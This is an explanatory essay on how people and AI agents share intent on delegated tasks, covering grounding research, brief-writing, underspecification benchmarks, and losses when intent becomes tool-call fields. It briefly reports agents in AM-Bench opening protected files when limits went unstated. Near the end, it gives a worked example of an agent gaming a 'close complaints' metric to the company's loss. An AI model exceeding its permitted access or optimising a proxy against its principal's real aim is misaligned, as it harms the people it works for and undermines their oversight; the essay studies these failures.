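# How people and AI agents coordinate on delegated tasks: stating intent, asking questions and keeping shared context

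## How people reach a shared understanding of a task

In delegation, one person, the *principal*, hands a task to another to carry out on the principal's behalf. The principal's instruction, with any attached documents, is the *brief*. Until recently the recipient was almost always another person, but now it is often an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or editing files. In both cases the principal's *intent*, meaning what they want from the task, includes more than they manage to say. People close most of that gap by talking, and psychologists and linguists have studied how they do it since the 1960s.

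Suppose Ruth, who runs a small research team, asks her colleague Daniel to send the customer survey to the board before Thursday. Daniel asks whether she means the summary or the full report. Ruth says the summary, maybe with the regional figures if they are ready. Daniel asks if those are the ones from Priya. Ruth says yes, then corrects herself and asks for Monday's version, because the earlier one had an error. Daniel repeats "Monday's." An hour later he messages her that page four still shows last year's total and asks whether to change it. She tells him to go ahead. At three he writes that the summary has gone out, with Monday's figures and the new total.

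The conversation took perhaps a minute. With only Ruth's first sentence to go on, Daniel could have sent the wrong document with the wrong numbers. He asked about the one part he could not work out himself. She hedged ("maybe", "if they are ready"), so he knew the regional figures were optional. He checked his guess about which figures she meant, she corrected her own answer before he could act on it, and he repeated the detail that had changed.

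Researchers use the term *common ground* for what Daniel and Ruth both know, and know that they both know, such as the fact that there is only one customer survey. *Grounding* is how they check, in conversation, that the listener has understood something well enough for the purpose. *Repair* is a turn in conversation that signals or fixes a misunderstanding, as Daniel's first question and Ruth's correction of herself both do.

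### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication*, still the standard account of how people establish understanding in conversation, that uttering a sentence is only half of telling somebody something. They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, speaker A offers an utterance, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will notice it and conclude that B has understood. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's analysis, he had not succeeded in asking her anything until he said "yeah", because she had understood the first part of his question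 but had heard the last few words without understanding them.

Clark and Brennan think people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so until somebody complains. An "uh huh" or a nod is the obvious kind, and unbroken attention is another. The most informative kind is a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question. If every "okay" needed its own "okay", nobody would ever finish a conversation, but a relevant next turn avoids this by showing understanding and moving the conversation forward at the same time. In delegated work, the next turn is often a piece of the work itself. Daniel's question about page four showed Ruth that he had the right document open, whereas an "okay" would have shown only that he believed he had understood.

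The amount of evidence two people need that one has understood the other depends on what they are trying to do. Clark and Brennan call this threshold the grounding criterion, which is met when both sides believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". When exact wording matters, people repeat what they heard. Callers to British directory enquiries did this with telephone numbers more than 70% of the time, and Daniel did it with "Monday's". When the identity of an object matters, speakers split the instruction. An expert helping a novice assemble a pump names the part, waits for an "okay", and then explains where it goes. The two sides can also set different thresholds. For example, a father teaching a game to a five-year-old may keep testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied.

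### What the hearer fills in

Daniel understood much that Ruth never said, including that he should use this year's survey and leave out the customers' names. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners can infer such things because they assume speakers are being cooperative. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) summarises his argument that speakers must fit each contribution to the purpose of the conversation at that point, which lets their partners work out what a speaker "implicated" beyond what the speaker "said". Grice set out this expectation in maxims: speakers should be truthful, relevant and straightforward, and should say enough but not too much.

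The last of these lets people draw conclusions from what is left unsaid. Ruth would have had to say so if she wanted last year's survey, and she didn't, so Daniel assumes she wants the current one. Such inferences are quick and usually right, but they depend on common ground. A new employee who has never seen what the board normally receives will make a different assumption just as readily.

Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to keep down the total work they do together, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. They point out that speakers rarely produce an instruction that is short, complete and correct the first time, because they are short of time, make slips, and often don't know enough about the listener to say what the listener needs. If Ruth gives Daniel a rough instruction and lets him ask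 questions, the two of them can do less work overall, since Daniel knows which part he is missing and she does not. A vague first instruction is therefore sensible, as long as the listener can easily reply.

### Ever fewer words

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed this sharing of effort in a laboratory experiment with eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen, each with the same twelve cards showing abstract figures from the puzzle game Tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in that order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

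Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%, so directors weren't using fewer words out of carelessness.

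Neither the falling number of cards nor practice at describing seems enough to explain why the descriptions got shorter. Later cards in a trial need less description because fewer cards remain to be told apart. But if that were the explanation, the drop from the first card to the last would have been about as steep on every trial, but it was 4.6 words per position on the first trial and 0.4 on the sixth. As for practice, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers shortened their names for a figure only if the listener could speak in return. People talking to a tape recorder shortened them less.

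The matchers' questions follow the same curve. On the first trial, matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements and asked the director to confirm a detail on 37%. By the sixth trial, these rates had fallen to 3% and 2%. After this early questioning, a name was enough. The task is easier than real delegation in one respect, because the director had the right answer laid out on the table, whereas Ruth may not have decided whether she wants the regional figures until Daniel asks.

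Forty years later, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a version of the experiment with AI partners (an LVLM is a language model that also takes in images). The pairs communicated by typed chat, the cards showed baskets, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played one role, both or neither. Over four rounds, the 32 human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% while using fewer words. When the model directed and a human matched, accuracy started at 85% and fell by roughly 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes added new wording to a description that had already worked, and sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked for clarification and then gave up. When a human directed and the model matched, accuracy started lowest of all and did not improve, and the exchanges were far longer.

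Zeng and colleagues had set the model's reasoning to its lowest level so that it would reply quickly. In a few follow-up runs with more reasoning, pairs made up of two copies of the model stayed between 83% and 100% accurate but were still wordy. The fall in accuracy may therefore be specific to the lowest setting. The failure to settle on short shared names seems to depend less on the setting, though the follow-ups were very small and included no humans.

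### How often people stop to fix things

Repair is common in informal conversation. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded family and friends talking in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases of a listener signalling trouble with what someone had just said, or one every 1.4 minutes.

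Listeners in all 12 languages had the same three basic options. They could say something like "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong, ask about one element ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). Together these made up 92% of cases. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to choose the most specific option they can. The estimated chance of a bare "Huh?" was 39% in undisturbed conditions and about twice that when there was noise or the listener was busy with something else. If a first attempt failed to clear things up, people seldom said "Huh?" on the second.

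A purely self-interested listener would say "Huh?" every time, since it takes almost no effort and leaves the speaker to do the rest. Offering a guess is more work for the listener, but it keeps the total effort low because the speaker can just reply "yeah." On average, the request and the fix together were about as long as the single utterance they repaired. Daniel's question to Ruth, the summary or the full report, likewise took only two words to answer.

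These were relaxed conversations, often over food or a game, so the rate may not be the same in an office. At a similar rate, two people discussing a task for ten minutes would stop about six times to clear something up, and a listener who asked nothing during a long brief would be unusual.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Repair depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to mention it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observe that listeners are under some pressure to let things pass. Questioning a plain statement hints that the speaker was unclear, or admits that the listener should have understood. So listeners tolerate some confusion, trusting that it will clear up later or won't matter.

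Speakers are not well placed to notice misunderstandings that listeners don't raise. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The study used 40 pairs of people and 16 sentences. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous, according to the university's own account by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. They still believed they had conveyed the intended meaning 72% of the time, as the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, reported. Listeners understood it 61% of the time.

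Most of the errors behind the eleven-point gap were speakers thinking they had been understood when they had not. Speakers felt understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but wrongly suspected failure in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. Both news accounts misreport the 46% as the share of "I was understood" judgements that were wrong, which actually works out to about one in four. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* reports the figure correctly, and only its reading agrees with the totals.

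Keysar and Henly also played recordings to 37 people who knew which meaning the speaker intended. These overhearers estimated the success rate at 56%, slightly below the actual rate. Knowing the intended meaning did not make them overestimate, so speakers' overestimation probably comes from the effort of trying to convey it. If that carries over to delegation, someone who has just written a brief is a poor judge of its clarity, and a colleague who knows the aim but didn't write the brief may be a better one.

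The listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which suggests that answering "Yes" to "Is that clear?" is weak evidence of understanding. A later experiment, quoted in the Language Log post *Illusions of understanding*, found a wider gap between perceived and actual understanding. Chinese listeners thought they had identified the speaker's meaning 85% of the time but had done so about 44% of the time. Familiarity with the language seems to increase this overconfidence. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated how well they understood the speaker more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a Chinese dialect.

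The experiments measure how badly people judge understanding when they have only their own impression to go on. None of these percentages is a rate of misunderstanding in daily life. Keysar and Henly deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, and their listeners had to guess, whereas Daniel could have asked.

### What the medium makes cheap or expensive

Asking back is easy across a desk and harder by letter. Clark and Brennan listed eight features of a medium that affect grounding, and compared seven media by them. Their scheme, simplified and cut to four media, looks like this:

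| Medium | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Face to face | Sharing surroundings, seeing and hearing each other, receiving messages at once, responding while the other speaks, keeping turns in order |
| Telephone | The same, without shared surroundings or sight |
| Typed chat | Receiving messages at once, keeping turns in order, rereading |
| Email or letter | Rereading, and revising before sending |

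When two people can see each other, a puzzled look is enough to prompt a clarification. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) review a study of remote bicycle repair in which people did better working side by side than over audio and video, while adding video to audio made no significant difference. They take this to mean that seeing the work is often more useful than seeing the other person's face. In related experiments, people who could see less of the shared workspace talked more and took longer to finish.

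A rough first instruction is workable when the other person can reply at once. Over email, handing the turn to the other person is a little like starting the conversation again, so people try to do more in each message. Fixing a misunderstanding with the other person's help then takes a great deal of effort, according to Clark and Brennan, so writers take more care before they send. Even then, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest, a distant writer can only try to ensure that readers "should have been able to understand", without finding out whether they did.

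The main advantage of text is that people can reread it. Ruth's spoken "Monday's" is gone once she has said it, but a written note would still be there when Daniel opens the folder. Poelitz and colleagues note that a careful message the reader can go back to may be especially valuable when one side knows much more than the other. But people write only as much as they think necessary, and Keysar and Henly's speakers show how wrong that judgement can be.

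A record can also help people remember things they would forget from conversation alone. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked out the layout of a bank. A shared space for writing up the solution helped them remember the arguments for it, but made no significant difference to how well they remembered the solution itself. The proposed explanation is that people check carefully that they agree on a conclusion, but are less careful about checking the reasons. Forgetting the reasons is a problem for someone carrying out a task, because they need them when circumstances change and the instruction no longer fits.

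### From conversation to delegated task

In a delegated task, these moves take place over hours or days. The task begins with the brief, which is only a presentation in Clark and Brennan's sense. The other person then asks questions, if they have any. The work itself usually turns up gaps that neither side foresaw, like the old total on page four. Corrections can come from the principal, who sees something going wrong, or from the person doing the work, who notices that an instruction does not fit. The report at the end gives the principal a last chance to compare the result with what they meant. These steps don't always happen in this order, and Daniel asked one of his questions halfway through the work. But a misunderstanding tends to take more work to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. Clark and Brennan remark that faults snowball, and one that Daniel could have cleared up in two words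 at the start may take him an afternoon to fix once the summary has gone to the board. Each question also takes some of Ruth's time, though.

An AI agent goes through the same steps as a human colleague. It has broader general knowledge than Daniel but knows very little about Ruth. Daniel could interpret Ruth's silences because he had worked with her, while an agent has only the written material it can access and its sense of what people usually mean by such a request. It also works fast, which leaves Ruth less time to look over and say that she meant Monday's version. It can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so over a long task it may lose track of something the two agreed at the start. They mostly communicate by typed chat, without nods or puzzled looks, and people behave differently when talking to an AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie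 in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

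## Writing the brief: what to say and what can be left open

Ruth could give Daniel a rough instruction because he could ask about it a moment later. An AI agent often starts work immediately and may finish before the principal looks at the screen again, so more depends on the brief. No brief can contain everything, and a principal who tried to write down every detail might as well do the task. The principal therefore has to work out which omissions would cause serious problems.

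### The parts of a brief

A full brief has six parts. The goal is the result the principal wants and how to tell when it is finished. The inputs are the files, records or systems to work from. The constraints are rules the result has to satisfy, such as a date range, a page limit or a method of calculation. The background is what an outsider would not know, such as the company's own definition of an active customer. The limits of authority cover which folders the recipient may open, what they may change, and what must wait for the principal's approval. The reason is what the principal wants the result for.

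These parts overlap, and they work better as a checklist than as a classification. Researchers also divide them differently, and the two main experiments on incomplete briefs for agents use "constraint" to mean different things.

### Why the reason matters

The reason for a task is easy to leave out, because the recipient can do the task without it as long as everything goes to plan. US Army orders include a statement of *commander's intent*, a short account of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. The idea entered the army's main operations manual in 1982. It came from a German tradition in which superiors said what to achieve and trusted subordinates to decide how. Subordinates need the statement most when the plan has failed, since the purpose may still apply when the detailed instructions no longer do.

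Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods tested how well this works in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order with a statement of intent, and four company commanders in the battalion used it to plan their parts of the operation. The researchers then gave each company commander two surprises. In one, the company could not carry out its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and its commander had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected the company commanders to respond, then judged their decisions.

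The decisions matched in 17 of 32 cases. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right decision by coincidence. In three more, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it as along the right lines. Without those six, the decisions matched in 11 of 32 cases, or 34%. The two officers had worked together for between a week and 21 months, and the length of time made no apparent difference. Company commanders who matched their superior's intent had generally gone back to the intent statement in the order, while those who missed it generally hadn't.

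The study had 16 company commanders and no comparison group working without a statement of intent, so we can't tell from it how much the statement helped. It still suggests that a written reason can fail because of either the writer or the reader. One brigade commander's long statement of intent consisted mostly of instructions to individual units. When a subordinate asked for clarification, the commander explained the purpose in one sentence, saying that if this unit failed, another would not be able to get through.

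The argument for telling AI agents the reason for a task comes mostly from experience with people. The experiments below remove goals, inputs and rules from briefs, but none removes the reason alone.

### What each omission costs an agent

A brief is *underspecified* if it leaves open something the right result depends on. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) created such briefs from tasks that agents could at least partly complete with full instructions. A language model marked the separate pieces of information in each brief and deleted one or two. The researchers then ran agents repeatedly on the shortened version to see whether the deletion mattered. This produced 285 variants of tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, where agents use a range of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software.

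The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the four or five models tested on each. Pu and colleagues use "constraint" for thresholds, time ranges and methods, and "context" for what is called background here.

| What the brief lacks | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 66% | 91% |
| Goal | 43% | 31% | 61% |
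| Constraint | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| Input | 40% | 30% | 84% |
| Context | 83% | not tested | 81% |
| Any of these | 44% | 30% | 73% |
| Any of these, with a user to ask | 73% | 37% | 79% |

The most damaging omission varies by task. Missing inputs did little damage in software repair, probably because an agent can search the code for the right file. In MCP-Atlas, missing constraints did the most damage. If a brief leaves out "in the last 12 months", for example, an agent can do the calculation correctly and still get the wrong number. Leaving out context appeared to do little harm, but each test included only about a dozen variants with missing context.

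The table also does not show how large a drop a typical omission causes in everyday use, because Pu and colleagues deliberately chose a large share of variants in which the deletion had made agents fail.

In the last row, agents could ask questions of a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the principal and knows the deleted information. This recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas but much less on TheAgentCompany. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) suggest in their own summary of *LHAW* that missing information can lead to further failures once work has begun.

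### Limits that nobody stated

Omitting the limits of authority has a different effect. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version had a full brief, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The study ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and ways to reach the user. This made 20,160 runs.

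Huang and colleagues use "constraints" to mean mainly permissions, such as which data the agent may open and what needs approval. Their "context" includes the inputs. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every limit in the full brief, including any limits missing from the version it received. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so the last column is an estimate.

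| What is wrong with the brief | Finished | Finished within limits | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
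| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Without a clear goal, agents left the work unfinished in most runs. Ambiguous context also harmed the work, and it led agents to process about 69% more text than with a full brief, probably because they were comparing possible sources. When the constraints were missing, agents finished just as often, but every finished run broke at least one rule.

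That zero partly reflects how Huang and colleagues wrote the tasks. In one task, an agent has to find a meeting time. The full brief forbids it to open protected files, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private information. The missing-constraints version drops the ban and the warnings, and also invites the agent to use any such material that seems useful. A new employee with that brief would probably open the files too. The result is good evidence that agents can't be relied on to guess an unstated limit, but weak evidence that they are careless.

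To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average for the same task, model and harness under the full brief, and left the other runs unchanged. The estimated gain is roughly the share of runs with a question multiplied by the improvement an answer would bring in those runs. This is about 24 percentage points for missing goals (31.8% times 76 points) and about 3 for missing constraints (4.9% times 65 points).

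Answers about goals and answers about constraints would thus be worth almost the same, but agents rarely asked about constraints. An agent has trouble starting without a goal, but it can proceed without being told its limits. The estimate of what answers are worth is generous, since it assumes they are complete and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

Huang and colleagues advise principals who are short of time to state the limits first, then the result they want, then the inputs. They did not test this advice, but it follows from the figures, because principals should take the most care over the gaps an agent is least likely to ask about.

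The two experiments seem to disagree about vague wording. Huang and colleagues found that missing information always led to less success than ambiguous information. Pu and colleagues found the reverse on TheAgentCompany tasks with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when they deleted a detail and on 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. They suspect that vague phrases encourage confident wrong guesses, while a deletion is easier to notice.

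Part of the disagreement arises because Huang and colleagues left agents' questions unanswered, which penalizes an agent that notices a gap and stops. They estimate that if the questions were answered, agents would do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but that this would not hold for context or constraints. At least for the goal, a phrase like "in a suitable format" may be worse than saying nothing, because it makes the brief look complete.

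### Specifying everything first, or refining along the way

Software developers seldom try to specify everything before the work starts. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with AI assistants inside their code editors. Only 5.86% of messages asked for something new, while 24.84% adjusted existing work and 7.21% redirected an assistant whose output ran but was not what the developer meant. Many of these messages were very short, such as "Nope, still gray."

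The first message was about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters against 499) and more often set out the task, supplied information or limited what the assistant could do. Some later changes corrected a misreading, but others arose because developers changed their minds or other parts of the system changed, and no opening brief could have covered those.

Tang and colleagues recorded what developers asked for, not whether it worked. Their sample leans towards personal projects, and they left out command-line agents, which do more work between messages. Developers may well refine their requests as they go simply because they didn't think hard enough at the start.

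Two benchmarks suggest that later feedback can make up for an incomplete brief. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), models attempting the same 61 tasks succeeded 40.3% of the time with the full specification at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, gained least, rising from 59.0% to 72.1%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 37.7% to 70.5%. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), models scored 9 to 18 percentage points lower in the first round with a vague request than with a detailed requirements document. After three rounds of feedback, all six models that started from the vague request scored higher than they had in one round with the document.

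These comparisons favour refinement, because the agent gets several attempts and someone who knows the right answer points out its mistakes. They are good evidence for responding to early results, but much weaker evidence for starting with a vague brief, since a detailed brief followed by the same feedback might do better.

Writing a specification first also helps. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent works out and records how a program should behave before another agent writes the code. The finished programs were 7–29% larger than those built directly. This fits the paper's explanation that agents without a specification stop early because they believe they have understood enough, but program size is only an indirect sign of completeness.

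Even a project that begins with a specification may involve a great deal of refining. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a large change to a program of 717,000 lines. After a request and one round of questions, the agent wrote a specification covering 110 files. It then took fourteen cycles of checking this against the code, at an average of 35 minutes each, before a cycle turned up no more errors. By then there had been about 85 corrections, some of them estimated because records were lost, and the specification covered 160 files. This is a single case, but it shows that refining can happen on paper as well as in the work itself. That is worth the trouble when mistakes in the work would be hard to undo. (Formal specifications, which software can check, take this approach further.)

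### What knowledgeable principals contribute

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people make and which they leave to the agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified who made each decision, based on the transcripts. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

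The model also rated each user's expertise in the task. A session counted as a verified success if the model rated it successful and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. Experts' messages also led to more work, with about twelve actions per message compared with five for novices.

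Expertise here means knowing the subject, which doesn't have to involve programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%.

The model rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of writing a better brief. The accountant's example suggests that the two are closely connected. An agent can usually work out how to write the script, but it can't know the firm's rules unless somebody supplies them.

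### A quarterly report, rewritten

Suppose Ruth types the following to an agent: "Can you put together the quarterly report from the sales data?" Here is a fuller version.

> Please write a two-page Word report on third-quarter sales for the board. They will use it on Thursday to decide whether to close the Leeds office. Take the figures from "Q3-final" in the finance folder, not from the live sales sheet. Subtract returns, and compare each region with the same quarter last year. An active customer is one who has bought something in the past twelve months. You can read anything in the finance folder except payroll, but don't change any files there, and don't send the report to anyone but me. Layout and charts are up to you. Leave out the forecast. I'll decide about that when I've seen a draft.

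The first sentence settles the goal. Without it, the agent might choose the wrong quarter, or write twenty pages for the sales team.

The second gives the reason, which matters most if something goes wrong. If the figures for a small region are incomplete, the agent can reasonably leave that region out and add a note. If the Leeds figures are incomplete, the report can't serve its purpose, and Ruth needs to know before Thursday. An agent told only to compare regions would have no grounds for treating the two cases differently.

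Ruth names the file because the live sheet also contains plausible numbers, so a report based on it would look normal. She includes the rules about returns and last year's figures for the same reason, since either could change the totals without any visible sign. She defines an active customer because the agent can't work out the definition from general knowledge. If she uses the definition often, she can put it in a standing instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every task.

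The agent is least likely to ask about the limits on what it may read, change and send. These limits also cover the actions that are hardest to reverse, since Ruth can't correct a report after the board has read it.

She leaves the layout and the charts to the agent. It has a good general idea of what a board report looks like, and she will see at a glance if she dislikes a chart. She says explicitly that these choices are open, so it's clear she didn't forget them. She hasn't decided whether to include a forecast, so she asks for a draft without one. This lets her put off the decision without the agent making it for her.

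If Ruth had time to add only two sentences, it would be sensible to use them for the file name and the limits. She can fix the length or layout with a short message after seeing the draft, but she could not tell from the draft whether the agent had used the wrong figures or opened the payroll records.

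## What is lost and gained when intent is written for machines

An agent can read Ruth's brief much as Daniel would, but it works through other software that can't. Airline systems, payment networks and file permissions accept only certain values in certain fields, so somebody has to turn what Ruth wants into those values.

### From a sentence to a tool call

Suppose Ruth has a dinner in Lisbon one Tuesday and tells her agent: "Find me a decent flight, nothing too early, and don't go mad on price." The agent acts through *tool calls*, messages that name a function in another program and fill in its fields. It takes the date and the cities from her calendar and sends this to a flight search:

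```
search_flights(from="MAN", to="LIS", date="2027-01-12",
    max_stops=1, depart_after="08:00", max_price=250,
    sort_by="price")
```

The cities and the date come through intact. The rest of the sentence does less well.

The agent chooses which function to call based on the words "find me". Ruth wants to see what is available, and she may still decide not to go. A search leaves that choice open, but if the agent goes on to call a booking function, there will be no field to record that she said "probably".

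The search has no field for "decent" either, so the agent uses the number of stops instead, which the search can count. Ruth may have meant legroom, or avoiding an airline that once lost her luggage.

Ruth's "nothing too early" becomes "no earlier than 08:00". She had no exact time in mind, and her vagueness was useful because how early is too early depends on what else is available. Her reason is also missing from the limit. If she just hates getting up in the dark, the limit is too strict, since 07:50 would be bearable. If she takes her son to school at half past eight, it is too loose, since even 09:00 is impossible.

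When written for a machine, "Don't go mad on price" becomes a £250 limit. The original phrase was a warning against extravagance, with exceptions that anyone would grant. For example, £400 might be reasonable if a strike had grounded all but one flight.

The fields also lose Ruth's priorities, since the search treats every limit as absolute. Say there are three flights that day:

| Departs | Arrives | Stops | Price | Result of the search |
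|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:50 | 10:45 | 0 | £110 | Excluded, ten minutes too early |
| 10:30 | 18:00 | 1 | £165 | Shown |
| 13:15 | 16:10 | 0 | £255 | Excluded, £5 too expensive |

The agent correctly reports that it found one flight within the limits, probably the one Ruth would like least. A friend doing the same job would have mentioned all three flights.

### What people can't spell out in advance

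More fields would help a little. Ruth could have one for legroom and another for how much she would pay to sleep an hour longer. But long before AI agents existed, several critics of formal systems argued that adding fields could never fully capture what a person wants.

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that words mean something only against a background of shared habits and concerns, which speakers can never fully state. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. The person looks, finds none, and learns that the water is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer was true but useless to somebody who wanted a drink. A rule that excluded water inside vegetables would fix this case, but it would give the wrong answer to somebody worried about damp. Winograd and Flores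 thought people notice most of this background only when something goes wrong. Ruth, for example, will discover part of what she means by a "decent" flight when an agent finds her one that she doesn't consider decent.

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, made a related argument about plans. Someone about to canoe down rapids may well plan a route from the bank, but once in the water has to respond to the current. The plan is a resource for acting well but does not determine each stroke. The same goes for instructions. Suchman called it an "intractable problem" to settle in advance what they will mean in every situation. According to the abstract, people get by through the "detection, repair or exploitation of differences in understanding".

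Suchman's evidence came from films of people learning to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system contained a model of what the user was trying to do, but it could detect little beyond button presses and the position of the machine's parts. The users talked to each other about what confused them, but the system could not detect this. If a user's mistake resembled the correct action, the system went on to the next instruction.

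Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to Suchman in 1993 that a program built on explicit symbols can respond to its circumstances if it keeps checking them. That seems right, and it limits Suchman's argument, which is strongest against a plan that software carries out without checking its circumstances and much weaker against a fixed limit. A cap of £250 means the same on the day of the flight as on the day Ruth set it, even if she would now like it to be higher.

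People also don't want to fill in the fields. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) drew on years of building interactive systems and watching people use them, and traced many unexpected problems to users' "unwillingness or inability to make structure, content, or procedures explicit". Sorting one's thoughts into categories is extra work, and a system may ask for the categories before the user knows what they should be. Users often reject such systems or find ways round them. *Tenfold*, by the research lab Ink & Switch, restates the point and adds that in the worst case the user has to enter bogus information. If a website requires an earliest departure time, Ruth will type 08:00 to get to the next page.

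Nobody feels this irritation when an agent fills in the form. The model enters a plausible value, and Ruth may never learn that the field existed. That is convenient for her, but the designer used to learn from her annoyance that the form was asking for a fact she didn't have.

Winograd and Flores continued to work with formal systems. They helped create the Coordinator, an office messaging program in which people labelled messages by type, such as request or promise, so the software could track who had committed to what. Suchman later objected that such labels serve managers who want to monitor and discipline their staff. Both sides assumed that labelling a promise makes it easier to hold someone to it.

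### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers met the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training. Ideally, a complete contingent contract would specify what happens in every possible state of the world, but real contracts fall well short of this. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

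Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because covering it would take more effort than it was worth. Some terms are useless because no court could verify them, which is roughly the problem with "decent". Sometimes both sides leave a term open because they expect to know more later, as Ruth did when she put off deciding about the forecast in her sales report.

A gap in a contract matters more when somebody is trying hard to maximise what the contract does cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on people with several duties, only some of which can be measured. For example, a garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need.

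A numerical example shows the same effect. Suppose a company gives an agent ten hours of computing time a day to handle complaints and tells it to close as many as possible. The longer the agent spends on each complaint, the more likely it is to solve the customer's problem. Each solved complaint is worth £10, and each one closed without being solved costs £5 because the customer comes back angrier.

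| Minutes per complaint | Closed | Solved | Closed but unsolved | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 24 | 96 | −£240 |
| 10 | 60 | 36 | 24 | £240 |
| 15 | 40 | 32 | 8 | £280 |
| 20 | 30 | 27 | 3 | £255 |

Five minutes is the best choice by a wide margin under the written instruction, but it is the only one that loses the company money. An agent that optimised less thoroughly and settled for ten minutes would have earned the company £240. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes this general pattern, in which designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important.

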